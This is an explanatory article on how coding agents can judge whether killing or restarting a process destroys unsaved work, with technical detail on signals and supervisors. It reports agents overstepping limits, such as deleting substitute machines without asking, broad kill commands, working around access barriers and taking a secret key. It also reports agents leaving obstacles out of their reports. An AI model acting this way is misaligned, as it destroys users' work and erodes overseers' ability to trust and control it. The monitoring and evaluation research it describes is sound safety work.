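# How AI agents can judge whether stopping or changing a running process destroys work

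## What makes an action on a running process reversible?

An action on a computer is reversible if somebody can later return the affected system to its previous state. The question of reversibility comes up constantly for coding agents, which are AI models that use tools such as a command line to edit files, run tests, and start and stop programs. An agent may want to stop a running program to free memory, or restart it so that a new setting takes effect. The program may hold work that exists nowhere else and that the agent's ordinary commands do not show. Before acting, the agent has to estimate what work it would destroy and whether anyone could recover it.

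### Where a process keeps its state

A program on disk is a file of instructions, and a process is that program running. *The Abstraction*, a textbook chapter on operating systems (Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau, 2019), describes a process by what it can read or change as it runs: its memory, the processor's registers (small stores inside the chip, one of which marks the next instruction) and its open files. The kernel, the core of the operating system, also keeps a record of each process. In xv6, a small teaching system, this record includes an identifying number (the PID), the parent process, the open files and the current directory. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare add the process's position in each file, the buffers of its network connections and the events it has yet to handle.

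Where a piece of state is stored determines whether it survives when an agent stops the process. The process's memory and nearly all of the kernel's record of it disappear. According to the *_Exit(3p)* page of the POSIX Programmer's Manual, part of the standard that Unix-like systems follow, the system unmaps the memory and closes the open files however the process ends. Data that the process has already written to a file survives and is called durable state. Effects on the outside world, such as a sent e-mail or an order placed with a supplier, also remain.

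Suppose a researcher starts a Python script, sweep.py, at nine in the morning. It runs a simulation with 5,000 different settings, adds each result to a list in memory, and writes the list to a file, results.csv, only after the last one. By three in the afternoon it has finished 4,100 settings. The script and its input data are safe on disk, but the results exist only in memory. An agent that lists the running processes sees a Python program that has used a lot of processor time, and it would see much the same if the program were stuck in a loop.

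The list of results determines what stopping the process would destroy, but it is hidden state because the agent's ordinary observations do not show it. Researchers often model this situation as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent's action changes the environment's state and the agent receives an observation that depends on the new state but may not reveal it. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) gives the example of an office agent that updates a customer record and gets back a success message. The state is the whole workspace, perhaps millions of files along with service configurations and logs.

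Reading a command closely does not help an agent much in judging whether its effects can be reversed. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) points out that a file edit specifies its changes in the call itself, whereas a shell command can run code whose behaviour the text does not show. For example, "kill 4127" identifies a process but does not show what it was doing.

### Restorable, compensable and irreversible actions

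An action is *restorable* if the agent can put the earlier state back exactly, from a record it can reach and has permission to use. It is *compensable* if the agent can't restore that state exactly but can take a further action to reach an acceptable equivalent, using a bounded amount of time and resources. An action that is neither is *irreversible*.

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) defines an action *a* as exactly undoable if there is an action *a*⁻¹ that, when done after *a*, returns the world to its earlier state, or exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ id. The paper also distinguishes the state of the world from the agent's context, which is the text of its instructions, reasoning and tool results so far. An agent can always cut its context back to an earlier point, but removing a mistaken kill command from its context does not restore the process it killed.

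Whether an action restores the earlier state or only compensates for the change depends on which differences matter. Enterprise Integration Patterns, a reference site on connecting business software, gives the example of a reversed bank transfer, which returns the balance to what it was but leaves two transfers on the record. Weber, Wada and colleagues (2013), in *Supporting Undoability in System Operations*, found many such differences in cloud computing. For example, a virtual machine that is stopped and started again may come back with a different network address. An operator undoing a change to the size of a web service can ignore a new creation timestamp, but not a new address if other programs have stored the old one. Weber and colleagues therefore ask the operator to list the properties that must be restored, and judge the undo against that list.

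Running sweep.py again is a compensation. It may reproduce every result, but it takes six hours of computing and of the researcher's waiting, and neither can be recovered. Zhai and colleagues treat elapsed time as unrecoverable and leave it out of the state they try to restore. That is reasonable for their purpose, but here it excludes most of the loss. If the researcher needs the numbers by five o'clock, a rerun that starts at three will finish too late to be an acceptable equivalent, so for that purpose the loss is irreversible.

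Recomputation also requires the same inputs, and some of them may be gone. A process that records live data from a sensor or a market feed cannot collect the same readings again unless somebody else stored them. A person can retype a form or a long answer, but rarely word for word. Random numbers cause a less obvious problem. Most programs calculate them from a starting value, the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. If the program took its seed from the clock and never recorded it, a second run will produce a different sample. That may be fine for an average over thousands of runs, but not for recovering the one run that found an unusually good solution.

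A coding agent may also have edited the script since the process started. Python is still running the old version, but a rerun would use the new one and might not reproduce the original results.

### Conditions for exact restoration

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes a five-level scheme for classing agents' actions by how far anyone can undo them. It sets three requirements for exact restoration. First, a full record of the prior state must exist, in a version history or in a copy made before the action. Second, the agent must already have the authority to write that state back without another person's help. Third, nobody outside can have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

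sweep.py fails at the first requirement, since nobody has copied its memory. This is the usual difficulty with processes, and it has an awkward consequence: without a record, the agent does not know what it should be returning to. Eiter, Erdem and Faber (2008), in *Undoing the effects of action sequences*, give this as the reason why undoing differs from ordinary planning, where the goal is known. A partial record is not enough. When Waghmare and Sufi tested web forms that had saved only the first edit of a draft, opening the page afresh brought back the first edit and none of the later text.

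An agent may have a record of what it changed but lack the authority to undo the change. A nightly backup may contain everything the agent needs, but only a system administrator can restore it. Or an audit log may show exactly which access rights the agent removed, although the agent cannot grant them again.

Reversibility also depends on whether an action's effects have left the machine. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between sessions, observes that payments and messages often cannot be literally undone because the agent does not own them. An effect can also be hard to reverse because someone has already seen it. In *Undo for Operators* (2003), Brown and Patterson built an e-mail server that an operator could rewind, and had to deal with users who had already read their mail. If the operator rewinds the server to correct the spam filter, a message that somebody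 read yesterday may vanish from the mailbox. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) concludes that designers should describe undo in terms of consequences. For example, reverting a local file does not retract a software release built from it.

Fourth, if several people or programs share the data, undoing the agent's change must leave intact any changes others have made since. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern*, a design guide for cloud software, warns that restoring the original state can overwrite those changes. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on four variants of a small text file. The agent edited one paragraph, a second writer edited another, and the test program then restored the agent's saved copy of the whole file. This erased the second writer's work in all four variants. A three-way merge, which compares both versions with their common original, removed the agent's edit and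 kept the later one. Where the two edits touched the same line, the merge made no change and left the conflict unresolved.

The same thing happened in a database, where an agent created a table and somebody else then added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its starting state, but it also deleted the row. A check that compared the database with its state before the agent acted would therefore report success. In Git, the version-control program, the standard command to go back one commit removed a colleague's newer commit from the branch and left the agent's own in place. These were small artificial cases in which nobody wrote during the rollback itself. They show that an exact restoration can destroy later work, but not how often this happens in practice.

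Undoing a change to a running process can erase other people's later work, mostly when the change was to a configuration file or a shared database. For example, an agent might change a server's settings, restart it, notice a fault an hour later and restore the old settings file, which would erase any correction a colleague had made to the file in that hour.

### The same command in different circumstances

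The same kill command can be reversible for one process and destroy work in another. If an agent stops a web server that it started to preview a page, it can restore the server with one command, because the server reads its files from disk and nobody is connected to it. Stopping a simulation that has run for a day and saved nothing loses the whole day's work.

In planning research, a branch of AI concerned with finding sequences of actions, *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (Faber, Morak and Chrpa, 2021) defines reversibility relative to a set of states *S*. If *a*[*s*] is the state that results from doing action *a* in state *s*, then *a* is uniformly *S*-reversible when a single sequence of actions π gives π[*a*[*s*]] = *s* for every *s* in *S* in which *a* is possible. Suppose *a* stops a process. If, in every state in *S*, the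 process would reload everything it has in memory when started again, then π is the command that starts it, assuming that the PID, which will be new, is not among the properties that matter. If *S* also includes a state in which the process holds a day of unsaved results, no single sequence can restore every state in *S*.

This is a reason to be cautious about schemes that give each tool a fixed label. Zhai and colleagues use such labels to calculate, before a task begins, what share of its tools can be safely undone. A fixed label works tolerably for sending an e-mail, which is hard to take back in any situation. But a single label for stopping a process would be either too strict for the preview server or far too lenient for the simulation.

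Waghmare and Sufi found the same difficulty with closing browser tabs. Reopening a closed tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested, but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a rich-text editor, the kind that allows bold type and headings, was lost in all three.

Weber and colleagues say an operator can check whether an operation can be undone in every possible situation, or only whether it can be undone in the present one. Most decisions don't need the first, stronger guarantee. The second check requires someone to inspect the present state first, and it is the one an agent needs when deciding about a particular process.

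### Reversibility, severity, likelihood and permission

An action is reversible if someone can undo it. This is easily confused with how bad the result would be if nobody could undo it, how likely the action is to be a mistake, and whether the agent is allowed to take it.

Two actions can be equally easy to undo but differ greatly in how severe their harm is. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026), a test of how agents respond to risk, starts from a request to shut down a computer at midnight while video-editing software is running. In a variant, the computer is running an intensive-care monitor. Somebody can switch either computer back on in the morning, but in the second case a patient may have died by then. Deleting the only copy of a scratch file, by contrast, is irreversible but usually harmless. *AURA-Eval* therefore varies reversibility separately from the intensity of the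 harm, the number of people or systems affected, and how much else depends on the target. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a study of automation in software security, also scores severity and reversibility separately. It ranks reversibility as the most important criterion because reversibility "converts an error into a cost". That is true, but the cost can still be enormous. Ten minutes of downtime at a payment company ends when the server restarts, but customers who could not pay may not come back.

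How likely an agent is to make a mistake depends on what it knows. It may have the wrong PID, or it may have the right one and misunderstand what the process is for. Being confident about either doesn't make the contents of memory recoverable. Waghmare and Sufi separate reversibility from the likelihood of a mistake by classifying each action on the assumption that it succeeds exactly as requested. For example, a kill command that works perfectly on sweep.py still destroys six hours of results.

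Whether an action is reversible is also separate from whether the agent has permission to take it. A user may knowingly authorise an irreversible action, for example by telling the agent to stop the simulation because its settings were wrong from the start. An agent may also be able to restore a colleague's process perfectly but lack permission to stop it. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) reproduces one coding agent's safety instructions, which treat the two questions separately. They tell the agent to consider how reversible an action is and how widely its effects could spread, and they limit a user's approval to the scope specified. They also tell it to investigate unfamiliar files before deleting them, because these may be the user's work in progress. The same advice applies to an unfamiliar process, although an agent can't inspect sweep.py's list of results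 as easily as it can read a file.

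## How have coding agents destroyed running work, and how often?

Companies that build coding agents have published several accounts of agents stopping or deleting things their users wanted to keep. One of the clearest is in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a document describing how the company tested the model. It includes summaries of sessions in which OpenAI staff used GPT-5.6 Sol as a coding agent and an automated monitor flagged its actions.

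### Choosing the wrong target

In one session, a user authorised the agent to delete three remote virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3 in the summary. The agent couldn't find them in the one namespace (a named group of resources) it searched. Without asking, it then picked machines 5, 6 and 7 instead, killed active processes and force-removed worktrees. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on machine 6 might be lost, and stopped after the user objected.

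A worktree is a working copy of a project's files that Git manages. Uncommitted edits exist only in that copy, so deleting it can destroy them even though they are saved on disk. Git normally refuses to remove a worktree that contains modified or untracked files unless the force option is used. Without that option, Git would have kept such edits and alerted the agent to them.

The agent's first mistake was to substitute three other machines for the ones the user had named. When a search for three names finds nothing, someone may already have deleted the machines, or they may be in another namespace. Neither possibility suggests that the user meant different machines, and the user's permission did not cover the substitutes, however similar they looked.

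The agent also had evidence that someone might be using the machines, because processes were active on them. It did not mention that work might be lost until it had removed the worktrees. OpenAI does not report how long the processes had been running or whether the user recovered anything, so the size of the loss is unknown.

### Stopping more than the user asked

An agent can identify the right process and still give a command that stops others too. For example, Anthropic has reported that when a user asked its model Mythos Preview to stop one evaluation (a test run of an AI model), the model stopped others as well.

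OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an agent that tried to run "kill -9 -1" when stuck processes were making every shell command hang. The command would have sent SIGKILL, which a process cannot catch, to every process the agent was allowed to kill on that machine, but it timed out and did not execute.

Killing processes by name is a less drastic version of the same mistake. In another reported case, an agent killed every process called "node", including its own editor. Node runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and a developer's web server, build tool and code editor may all depend on it. Similarly, an agent that killed every "python" process to clear a stuck test would also stop sweep.py.

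### Missing a connection to other work

Sometimes an agent specifies exactly what it wants to delete but doesn't know what is connected to it. A Windows junction, for example, is a directory entry that points to another directory. If a program recursively deletes a folder and follows a junction inside it, it also deletes files stored elsewhere. One agent reportedly deleted 48,000 files this way.

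The hidden state can also include other agents, which are running programs and may be halfway through tasks for somebody else. Anthropic has reported that Mythos 5 agents sharing a directory killed each other.

### Why an obstacle can lead to a destructive action

OpenAI attributes most misbehaviour by its coding agents to a mix of eagerness to finish and a permissive reading of instructions, in which the agent assumes it may do anything nobody has explicitly forbidden. The virtual machine case fits this, since nobody had told the agent to leave machines 5, 6 and 7 alone. OpenAI suspects that GPT-5.6 Sol's greater persistence at its highest reasoning settings is partly responsible. It also found that the effects can be stronger when the agent's standing instructions emphasise persistence.

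OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a later test of how often agents try to work around a barrier, such as an access-denied error, that they should respect. Each trial begins just after the agent has met the barrier. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to complete the task in 64% of trials, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 19%. These figures don't measure how often the models cause damage, because most of the situations had low stakes and OpenAI switched off additional controls that might have stopped the agents in normal use.

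Long sessions may make it harder for an agent to keep track of what it is allowed to do. OpenAI tested this with dots, always-on agents powered by GPT-6 Astra. Each dot received a series of related tasks in one persistent environment, and the scope of its authority often changed between tasks without the user saying so. When OpenAI increased the number of tasks between the first and the last from five to ten, the share of trials with a moderate violation rose from 8.6% to 19.7%. OpenAI's examples are mild, such as an edit to a shared document, but the same confusion could lead an agent to treat permission to stop processes in one task as permission to stop them in the next.

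Dots did better when the change was explicit. In a separate test, OpenAI changed the environment partway through a single task, for example by revoking a permission. Dots passed 45 of 49 trials, including all 17 in which the permission changed explicitly.

### OpenAI's overwrite test

Incident reports show how agents go wrong but not how often, because they rarely include the number of similar sessions that ended well. To measure the rate, someone has to give an agent many tasks and count the failures.

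OpenAI's destructive-actions test, which covers files, gives an agent a task in an environment where the testers have planted changes and data belonging to the user. One score measures how well the agent avoids overwriting them. A second score also requires the agent to complete the task correctly.

| Model | Avoids overwriting | Avoids overwriting and completes the task correctly |
|---|---|---|
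| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

If the scores are shares of trials, GPT-5.6 Sol overwrote something it should have kept in about one trial in six. These tasks are deliberately difficult, so the rate in ordinary work is probably much lower.

The avoidance score alone is a poor guide to which agent is more useful, because an agent that did nothing would score 1.00. GPT-5.6 Sol had a lower avoidance score than GPT-5.5, but it was slightly more successful in the trials where it avoided overwriting, and the two agents' combined scores are equal. Sol left the user's changes intact but failed the task in about 39% of trials, compared with 44% for GPT-5.5. Sol is still the worse choice for someone whose only copy of a file is at risk, because an overwrite matters more to them than an unfinished task.

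OpenAI tested and deployed earlier models with extra instructions meant to stop them overwriting things. It trained the GPT-5.6 models to avoid overwriting without such instructions, while also trying to make them more autonomous. OpenAI does not say whether GPT-5.5 had the extra instructions when it scored 0.88. If it did, removing them may account for some of the drop to 0.83.

OpenAI also used the test to check whether another model could tell from an agent's written reasoning that the agent was mishandling the user's changes. The monitoring model was much better at detecting this in GPT-5.6 Sol than in GPT-5.5, because Sol described its planned deletions and reversions more explicitly. OpenAI notes that Sol did not necessarily make more of them. A companion test looks for the opposite fault, in which an agent avoids work by asking for permission it does not need.

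### Newer models in simulated workplaces

The GPT-5.6 scores are now mainly of historical interest, since OpenAI has released two further generations. The overwrite test is missing from the model-safety section of the GPT-6 Astra card, where one would expect it. The card reports a different test, set in workplace software for messaging, e-mail, web browsing, project management and sales. Its tasks involve ambiguous instructions, complicated permissions and similar resources that an agent could confuse, much as GPT-5.6 Sol substituted one set of virtual machines for another. Every task can be completed safely.

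OpenAI ran the test with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions telling the agent when it must stop and ask the user. Users get the policy by default. Two of the categories in the results concern destroyed or interrupted work:

| Model | Destructive action, no policy | Destructive action, with policy | Service disruption, no policy | Service disruption, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
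| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.4% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.4% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in both categories. The policy also reduced destructive actions to zero for the three older models, but it did not do the same for service disruption, the category closest to stopping a running process. That rate fell for one model, stayed the same for another and rose slightly for two. These differences are small, and without the number of trials it is hard to know whether any of them is real. The policy may have worked better on destructive actions because agents recognise a deletion as something to ask about but treat a restart as routine.

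### Rates in simulated coding work

OpenAI has also estimated how often its agents misbehave in ordinary coding. It took 54,218 tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent, and removed the final turn from each conversation. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra then each produced a new final turn. Another model simulated the tools' responses and could run code in a reconstructed copy of the workspace.

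A monitor graded the results for severity from 0 to 4. Severity 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 flags at severity 3 or above, about one in 740 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra received 34, about one in 1,600. In a similar comparison over 50,319 tasks, the cheaper GPT-6 Sol received 42 flags and GPT-5.6 Sol received 66.

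Destroyed work accounts for an unknown share of these totals. The monitor covers 11 categories of misbehaviour, including deception and misuse of credentials. OpenAI describes four of Astra's severity-3 cases, and none involves deleting data or killing a process. In one, the agent took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages. In another, it weakened a safeguard on software releases.

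The rates could also be too low, because only the final turn was new and the simulation could not catch a destructive action either model might have taken earlier in a session. The simulated sessions were also imperfect imitations. When OpenAI asked a model to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, while 50% would mean it could not tell them apart.

An agent may behave more carefully if it suspects it is being tested. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI repeated the comparison using only tasks in which neither model showed such awareness, and Astra still had about 57% fewer severity-3 flags than Sol. Awareness is therefore less likely to explain the improvement, though an agent can suspect a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

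OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that OpenAI found both performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but more often left known obstacles out of their reports. If an agent deletes a substitute machine and leaves out that it failed to find the original, the user may not start looking for lost work until much later. Mowshowitz is less reassured by the similar scores because he expects such tests to become more misleading as models advance.

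### What the tests leave out

OpenAI's overwrite test covers changes in a workspace, where a tester can compare the files before and after. Loss of work held in memory is harder to score. To test an agent on sweep.py, a tester would have to start a process with valuable unsaved results, give the agent a plausible reason to stop it, and record what the agent checked and what it destroyed. The workplace test comes closer with its service-disruption category, but interrupting a service may not destroy any work, and killing a simulation may destroy a day's work without disrupting anyone else. OpenAI's published results do not separate service disruption from lost work.

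Reconstructing a workspace has a similar limitation. It can restore the files a coding task used, but not the memory of every process that was running at the time. A simulated kill command may therefore appear harmless when the real one would have destroyed work.

Monitors may also miss the mistakes that hidden state makes most likely. In the coding simulations, OpenAI judged misbehaviour from the agent's written reasoning, which may show when an agent knowingly deletes a user's files. But an agent that mistakes sweep.py for a stuck process would write that it is clearing a stuck process, and a monitor with no better information about the process would have little reason to flag the action.

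## What is lost when a process is stopped, restarted or changed?

How much work an agent destroys by stopping a process depends on which signal it sends, how the program responds and how much time the program has to respond. The researcher's script, sweep.py, would lose its 4,100 results if any signal ended it. A few more lines of code would have protected the results against some signals but not others.

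### What each signal does

A signal is a notification that the kernel delivers to a process. According to *signal(7)*, a page of the Linux manual, a process can let the signal take its default effect, ignore it, or catch it with a handler, a function the programmer wrote to respond to it. A process cannot catch or ignore SIGKILL or SIGSTOP.

| Signal | Usual source | Default effect | Can the process catch it? | Cleanup that can run |
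|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGTERM | A plain "kill" command, or a service manager | Ends the process | Yes | Only what a handler does |
| SIGINT | Ctrl+C | Ends the process | Yes | Only what a handler does; Python has one built in |
| SIGHUP | A terminal that closes | Ends the process | Yes | Only what a handler does; many servers reload their settings instead |
| SIGKILL | "kill -9" | Ends the process | No | None |
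| SIGSTOP | "kill -STOP" | Pauses the process | No | None, but memory stays intact |

SIGTERM, often described as the safe way to end a process, doesn't save any work by itself. Unlike SIGKILL, it lets a program run a handler, which may save the work before the process exits. If the program has no handler for it, SIGTERM ends the process as abruptly as SIGKILL does. Linux shows which signals a process catches, but not what its handlers do.

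If a process has a handler for a signal, the kernel records where the process was, runs the handler, and then resumes the process at the same point unless the handler ended it. A program can therefore keep working for several minutes after SIGTERM while it finishes a calculation and writes the result. Sending SIGTERM again rarely helps. Ordinary signals don't queue, so if a process is temporarily blocking SIGTERM, it later receives five copies as one. Repeating SIGINT can do harm, because some programs quit without saving on a second Ctrl+C.

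A few signals that some programs treat as requests for information terminate a process by default. For example, the copying program dd prints its progress when it receives SIGUSR1, a signal that programmers can use for any purpose. An agent that sends SIGUSR1 to sweep.py to get a progress report will end the process.

### Why a Python script treats SIGTERM and SIGINT differently

Python installs a handler for SIGINT but not for SIGTERM. SIGINT raises a KeyboardInterrupt exception in the running program, according to the documentation of Python's *signal* module. If the exception ends the program, Python leaves each block of code in turn, runs any cleanup the programmer attached to it, and closes the files. SIGTERM kills the program without any of these steps. Functions that the program registered to run at exit don't run either, because Python skips them when a signal it does not handle kills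 the program, according to the documentation of its *atexit* module.

Whether a Python process runs its exit functions can depend on which signal stops it. Baker (2010) wrote a script that registered an exit function and then slept in a loop, and the function ran when Baker sent SIGINT. In reply, Olsen (2010), in *Correction to atexit documentation*, suggested trying SIGTERM to see a signal kill the process directly. Early documentation of Python's *signal* module, however, describes an interpreter that caught SIGTERM so that cleanup could run first.

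Stopping sweep.py with SIGINT would also lose the results, because the resulting exception would skip the final step that writes results.csv. If the researcher had put the write in a "finally" block, which Python runs even after an exception, the script would have saved all 4,100 results on SIGINT but not on SIGTERM.

An agent also can't assume that SIGINT will work on every Python process. Python doesn't install its SIGINT handler if the signal is already being ignored when Python starts. When a shell script starts a program in the background with "&", the shell normally sets it to ignore SIGINT, and coding agents often start long jobs this way. Even when the handler is installed, Python runs it only between its own instructions, so a long calculation in a C library can delay it indefinitely. If the agent sees no response in either case and sends SIGKILL, it may destroy work that a working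 SIGINT handler would have saved a minute later.

A KeyboardInterrupt can also arrive at a bad moment, such as after the program has taken a lock but before it has arranged to release it. Python's documentation therefore recommends that complex programs install their own SIGINT handler, which can record the request and let the program stop at a safe point.

### What the kernel does when a process ends

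When the kernel removes a process's memory, it also removes any output still buffered there, even if the program has already called a function to write it. Most programs collect output in a buffer and hand it to the kernel in batches, because writing to a file in many small pieces is slow. The POSIX Programmer's Manual specifies that an immediate exit does not flush these buffers. The C language standard lets each system decide whether to flush them, but the 2024 edition of POSIX, which the programming blogger yohhoy (2026) quotes, keeps the rule that they are not flushed.

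Suppose the researcher had written sweep.py to add each result to results.csv as soon as it was ready. With an 8-kilobyte buffer and 40-byte rows, a SIGKILL could still lose about the last 200 results, and the file might end mid-row. This is far better than losing all 4,100, but the researcher would have to notice the damaged row before using the file.

Data that a program has handed to the kernel survives the process. Under POSIX, any read after a completed write returns the new data, according to *write(2)*. The data may be only in the kernel's cache, an area of memory where the kernel keeps file contents before copying them to disk, but the kernel will copy it whether or not the process still exists. Data can still be lost in two cases. A single write may transfer only part of the data, and the rest is lost if the process dies before sending it. On some network file systems, the kernel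 may also discover that there is no space only after it has reported a successful write. It reports the error when the program next writes, synchronises or closes the file, so a program that has already died cannot respond to it.

The kernel then closes the process's open files, which can destroy data. On Unix-like systems, deleting a file removes its name, but the contents remain for as long as any process has the file open. If an agent deletes a large log file to free disk space while a server is still writing to it, someone can still copy the contents through the server's open file. When the agent stops the server, the kernel closes the file and the contents are lost for good.

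Closing the files also releases any kernel locks that the process held on them. Another program waiting for a lock can then go ahead, even if the dead process had changed only half of the file. Some programs instead mark a resource as busy by creating an ordinary file, often with a name ending in ".lock", and delete it when they finish. The kernel doesn't treat this file as a lock and leaves it in place when the process dies, so the program may not start again until somebody removes it.

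Shared memory, which several processes can use, may also survive when a process ends. The kernel detaches System V segments, an older type of shared memory, from the process without deleting their contents. Another process can still read the contents until someone removes the segment or the machine restarts.

When a process ends, its children usually keep running. According to *_exit(3)*, the kernel makes init, the first process on the system, their new parent, or another process that has registered for that role. If the researcher had started sweep.py through a small launcher, an agent that killed only the launcher would free almost no memory. The agent might then restart the job, leaving two copies running, both due to write to results.csv.

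Finally, the kernel notifies the parent process. If the parent is a service manager, it may start a new copy immediately. If it is a shell script, it may move on to its next command. When a script runs sweep.py and then deletes the input data, killing sweep.py can trigger the deletion unless the script is set to stop on errors. The agent would then have destroyed both the results and the data needed to compute them again.

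SIGQUIT and SIGABRT also end the process by default, but the kernel may first save an image of its memory in a core file. The POSIX Programmer's Manual notes that this image may be enough to reconstruct the state of the process. Programmers use core files mostly to investigate crashes, and getting a Python list out of one takes considerable skill. Many systems also limit the size of core files or turn them off, so an agent shouldn't count on finding one.

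### Stopping a process and crashing the machine

The kernel's cache protects data only while the kernel is running, so any cached data that has not reached the disk is lost if the machine crashes or loses power. A program can guard against this by calling fsync, which waits until the storage device reports that it has the file's data. According to *fsync(2)*, a program may also need a separate fsync call on the directory, because a new file's contents can reach the disk before its name does.

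| Where the data is | After somebody kills the process | After the machine crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The process's memory, including its output buffers | Lost | Lost |
| The kernel's cache, after a completed write | Survives | May be lost |
| The disk, after a successful fsync | Survives | Survives |
| A deleted file that only this process has open | Lost | Lost |
| A System V shared memory segment | Survives | Lost |

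An agent that kills a single process can therefore ignore fsync and check only whether the program has passed its data to the kernel. Fsync matters when the agent is about to cut the power to a machine or force a virtual machine off. An orderly reboot is less dangerous for files, because the system writes cached data to disk as it shuts down, but it ends every process on the machine.

Some files last only as long as the storage that holds them. Many Linux systems keep /tmp in memory, so its files survive the process that wrote them but not a reboot. A container, a group of processes with its own isolated view of the system, normally has a private layer of files. Docker keeps this layer when the container stops and deletes it when the container is removed. If the user started the container with the "--rm" option, Docker removes it automatically when it stops, so stopping it destroys any results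 that the program saved only inside the container.

### How far a kill command reaches

Small differences in a kill command can change how many processes it affects. *kill(2)* defines the target by the number given. A positive number means one process, so "kill 4127" sends SIGTERM to process 4127. A negative number means a process group, which is a set of related processes such as all the programs in one pipeline, so "kill -- -4127" sends SIGTERM to every process in group 4127. Zero means the sender's own group, which may include the agent's shell and other jobs it started.

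The target -1 means every process that the sender has permission to signal, except init and some system processes, which is why the "kill -9 -1" command that OpenAI reported was so dangerous. According to GNU's documentation for *kill*, "kill -- -1" sends all of these processes SIGTERM, the default signal. In "kill -1 4127", however, -1 is the signal number, so the command sends SIGHUP to process 4127 only.

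Permissions offer little protection. An ordinary user may signal any process that runs under the same account, so an agent working under the researcher's account can kill the researcher's editor and simulations as easily as the test server it started itself. When an agent signals a process group, the call succeeds if the kernel delivers the signal to at least one member, whether or not any process ends.

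Stopping one process can also end another that depends on it. Suppose the researcher ran sweep.py with its progress messages going through tee, a small program that copies them to a log file. Killing tee stops the log, but it can also end sweep.py. The next time sweep.py sends a message, the write fails because nothing is reading from the other end. Python raises an exception, and unless the script catches it, sweep.py ends without saving its results. Many programs in other languages would receive the signal SIGPIPE, which ends them by default.

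The main process in a container usually has process ID 1 inside it, and process 1 receives only signals for which it has installed a handler, except for SIGKILL or SIGSTOP sent from outside the container. A plain Python script running as process 1 therefore doesn't end on SIGTERM, but keeps running until Docker's timeout expires and Docker sends SIGKILL. The kernel then kills everything else in the container, including child processes that would have survived on an ordinary system.

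### Grace periods

Most long-running services have a supervisor, a program that starts, stops and restarts them. When an agent asks a supervisor to stop a service, the supervisor normally sends SIGTERM, waits for a grace period, and sends SIGKILL to whatever is still running. These are the usual defaults:

| Supervisor | What it manages | Default grace period |
|---|---|---|
| systemd | Services on most Linux systems | 90 seconds |
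| Docker | Containers on one machine | 10 seconds for Linux containers |
| Kubernetes | Containers across many machines | 30 seconds |
| Slurm | Jobs on a shared computing cluster | 30 seconds |

Administrators can change all of these. In 2022 Sebastiaan van Stijn removed the 10-second figure from the page for Docker's *stop* command because the background Docker service sets the default, which may differ.

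The supervisors also differ in which processes get the warning. By default, systemd sends SIGTERM to every process in the service, while Docker sends it only to the container's main process. If that process is a shell that started the real program as a child, the shell may not pass the signal on. The program then runs normally for ten seconds until Docker kills it, with no chance to save. In Kubernetes, a container can have a command that runs before SIGTERM, but the 30 seconds start when this command starts, so a command that takes 25 seconds leaves the program only five.

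Mistakes about grace periods are easy to make. Auchterlonie (2016) reported that systemd's manual described one timeout before SIGTERM and an equal one before SIGKILL. systemd actually sent SIGTERM at once, so a service had half as long before SIGKILL as the manual implied. Developers of Proxmox, a system for running virtual machines, found a bug in which systemd applied its 90-second default where they had expected no limit.

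If a program needs more time to save than it has, SIGKILL interrupts it partway through. Suppose a simulation responds to SIGTERM by writing 40 gigabytes of memory to a disk that accepts 500 megabytes a second, which takes 80 seconds. Systemd waits 90 seconds by default before sending SIGKILL, so the simulation finishes saving. Docker waits 10 seconds by default, so the simulation is killed after writing about five gigabytes. If the program was writing over its previous save, which is the simplest way to program it, the new copy is incomplete and the old one is damaged, so the agent has also destroyed work that was safe before it asked the program to stop.

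Programs can avoid this by writing to a new file, calling fsync, and renaming the new file over the old one only when it is complete. McVittie, a developer who shortened systemd's 90-second limit to 10 seconds for the Apertis system, considered that a long limit can keep a user waiting to uninstall a program, while a short one may kill a program with a lot of state to save before it finishes. McVittie hoped such programs would write their files in a crash-safe way.

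An agent can often lengthen the grace period. For example, "docker stop -t 300" gives the container five minutes to exit. An agent that sends SIGTERM by hand and follows it with SIGKILL two seconds later allows far less time than any of the defaults.

### What a restart changes

Restarting a process loses everything that stopping it loses, and the service may also fail to come back or come back changed.

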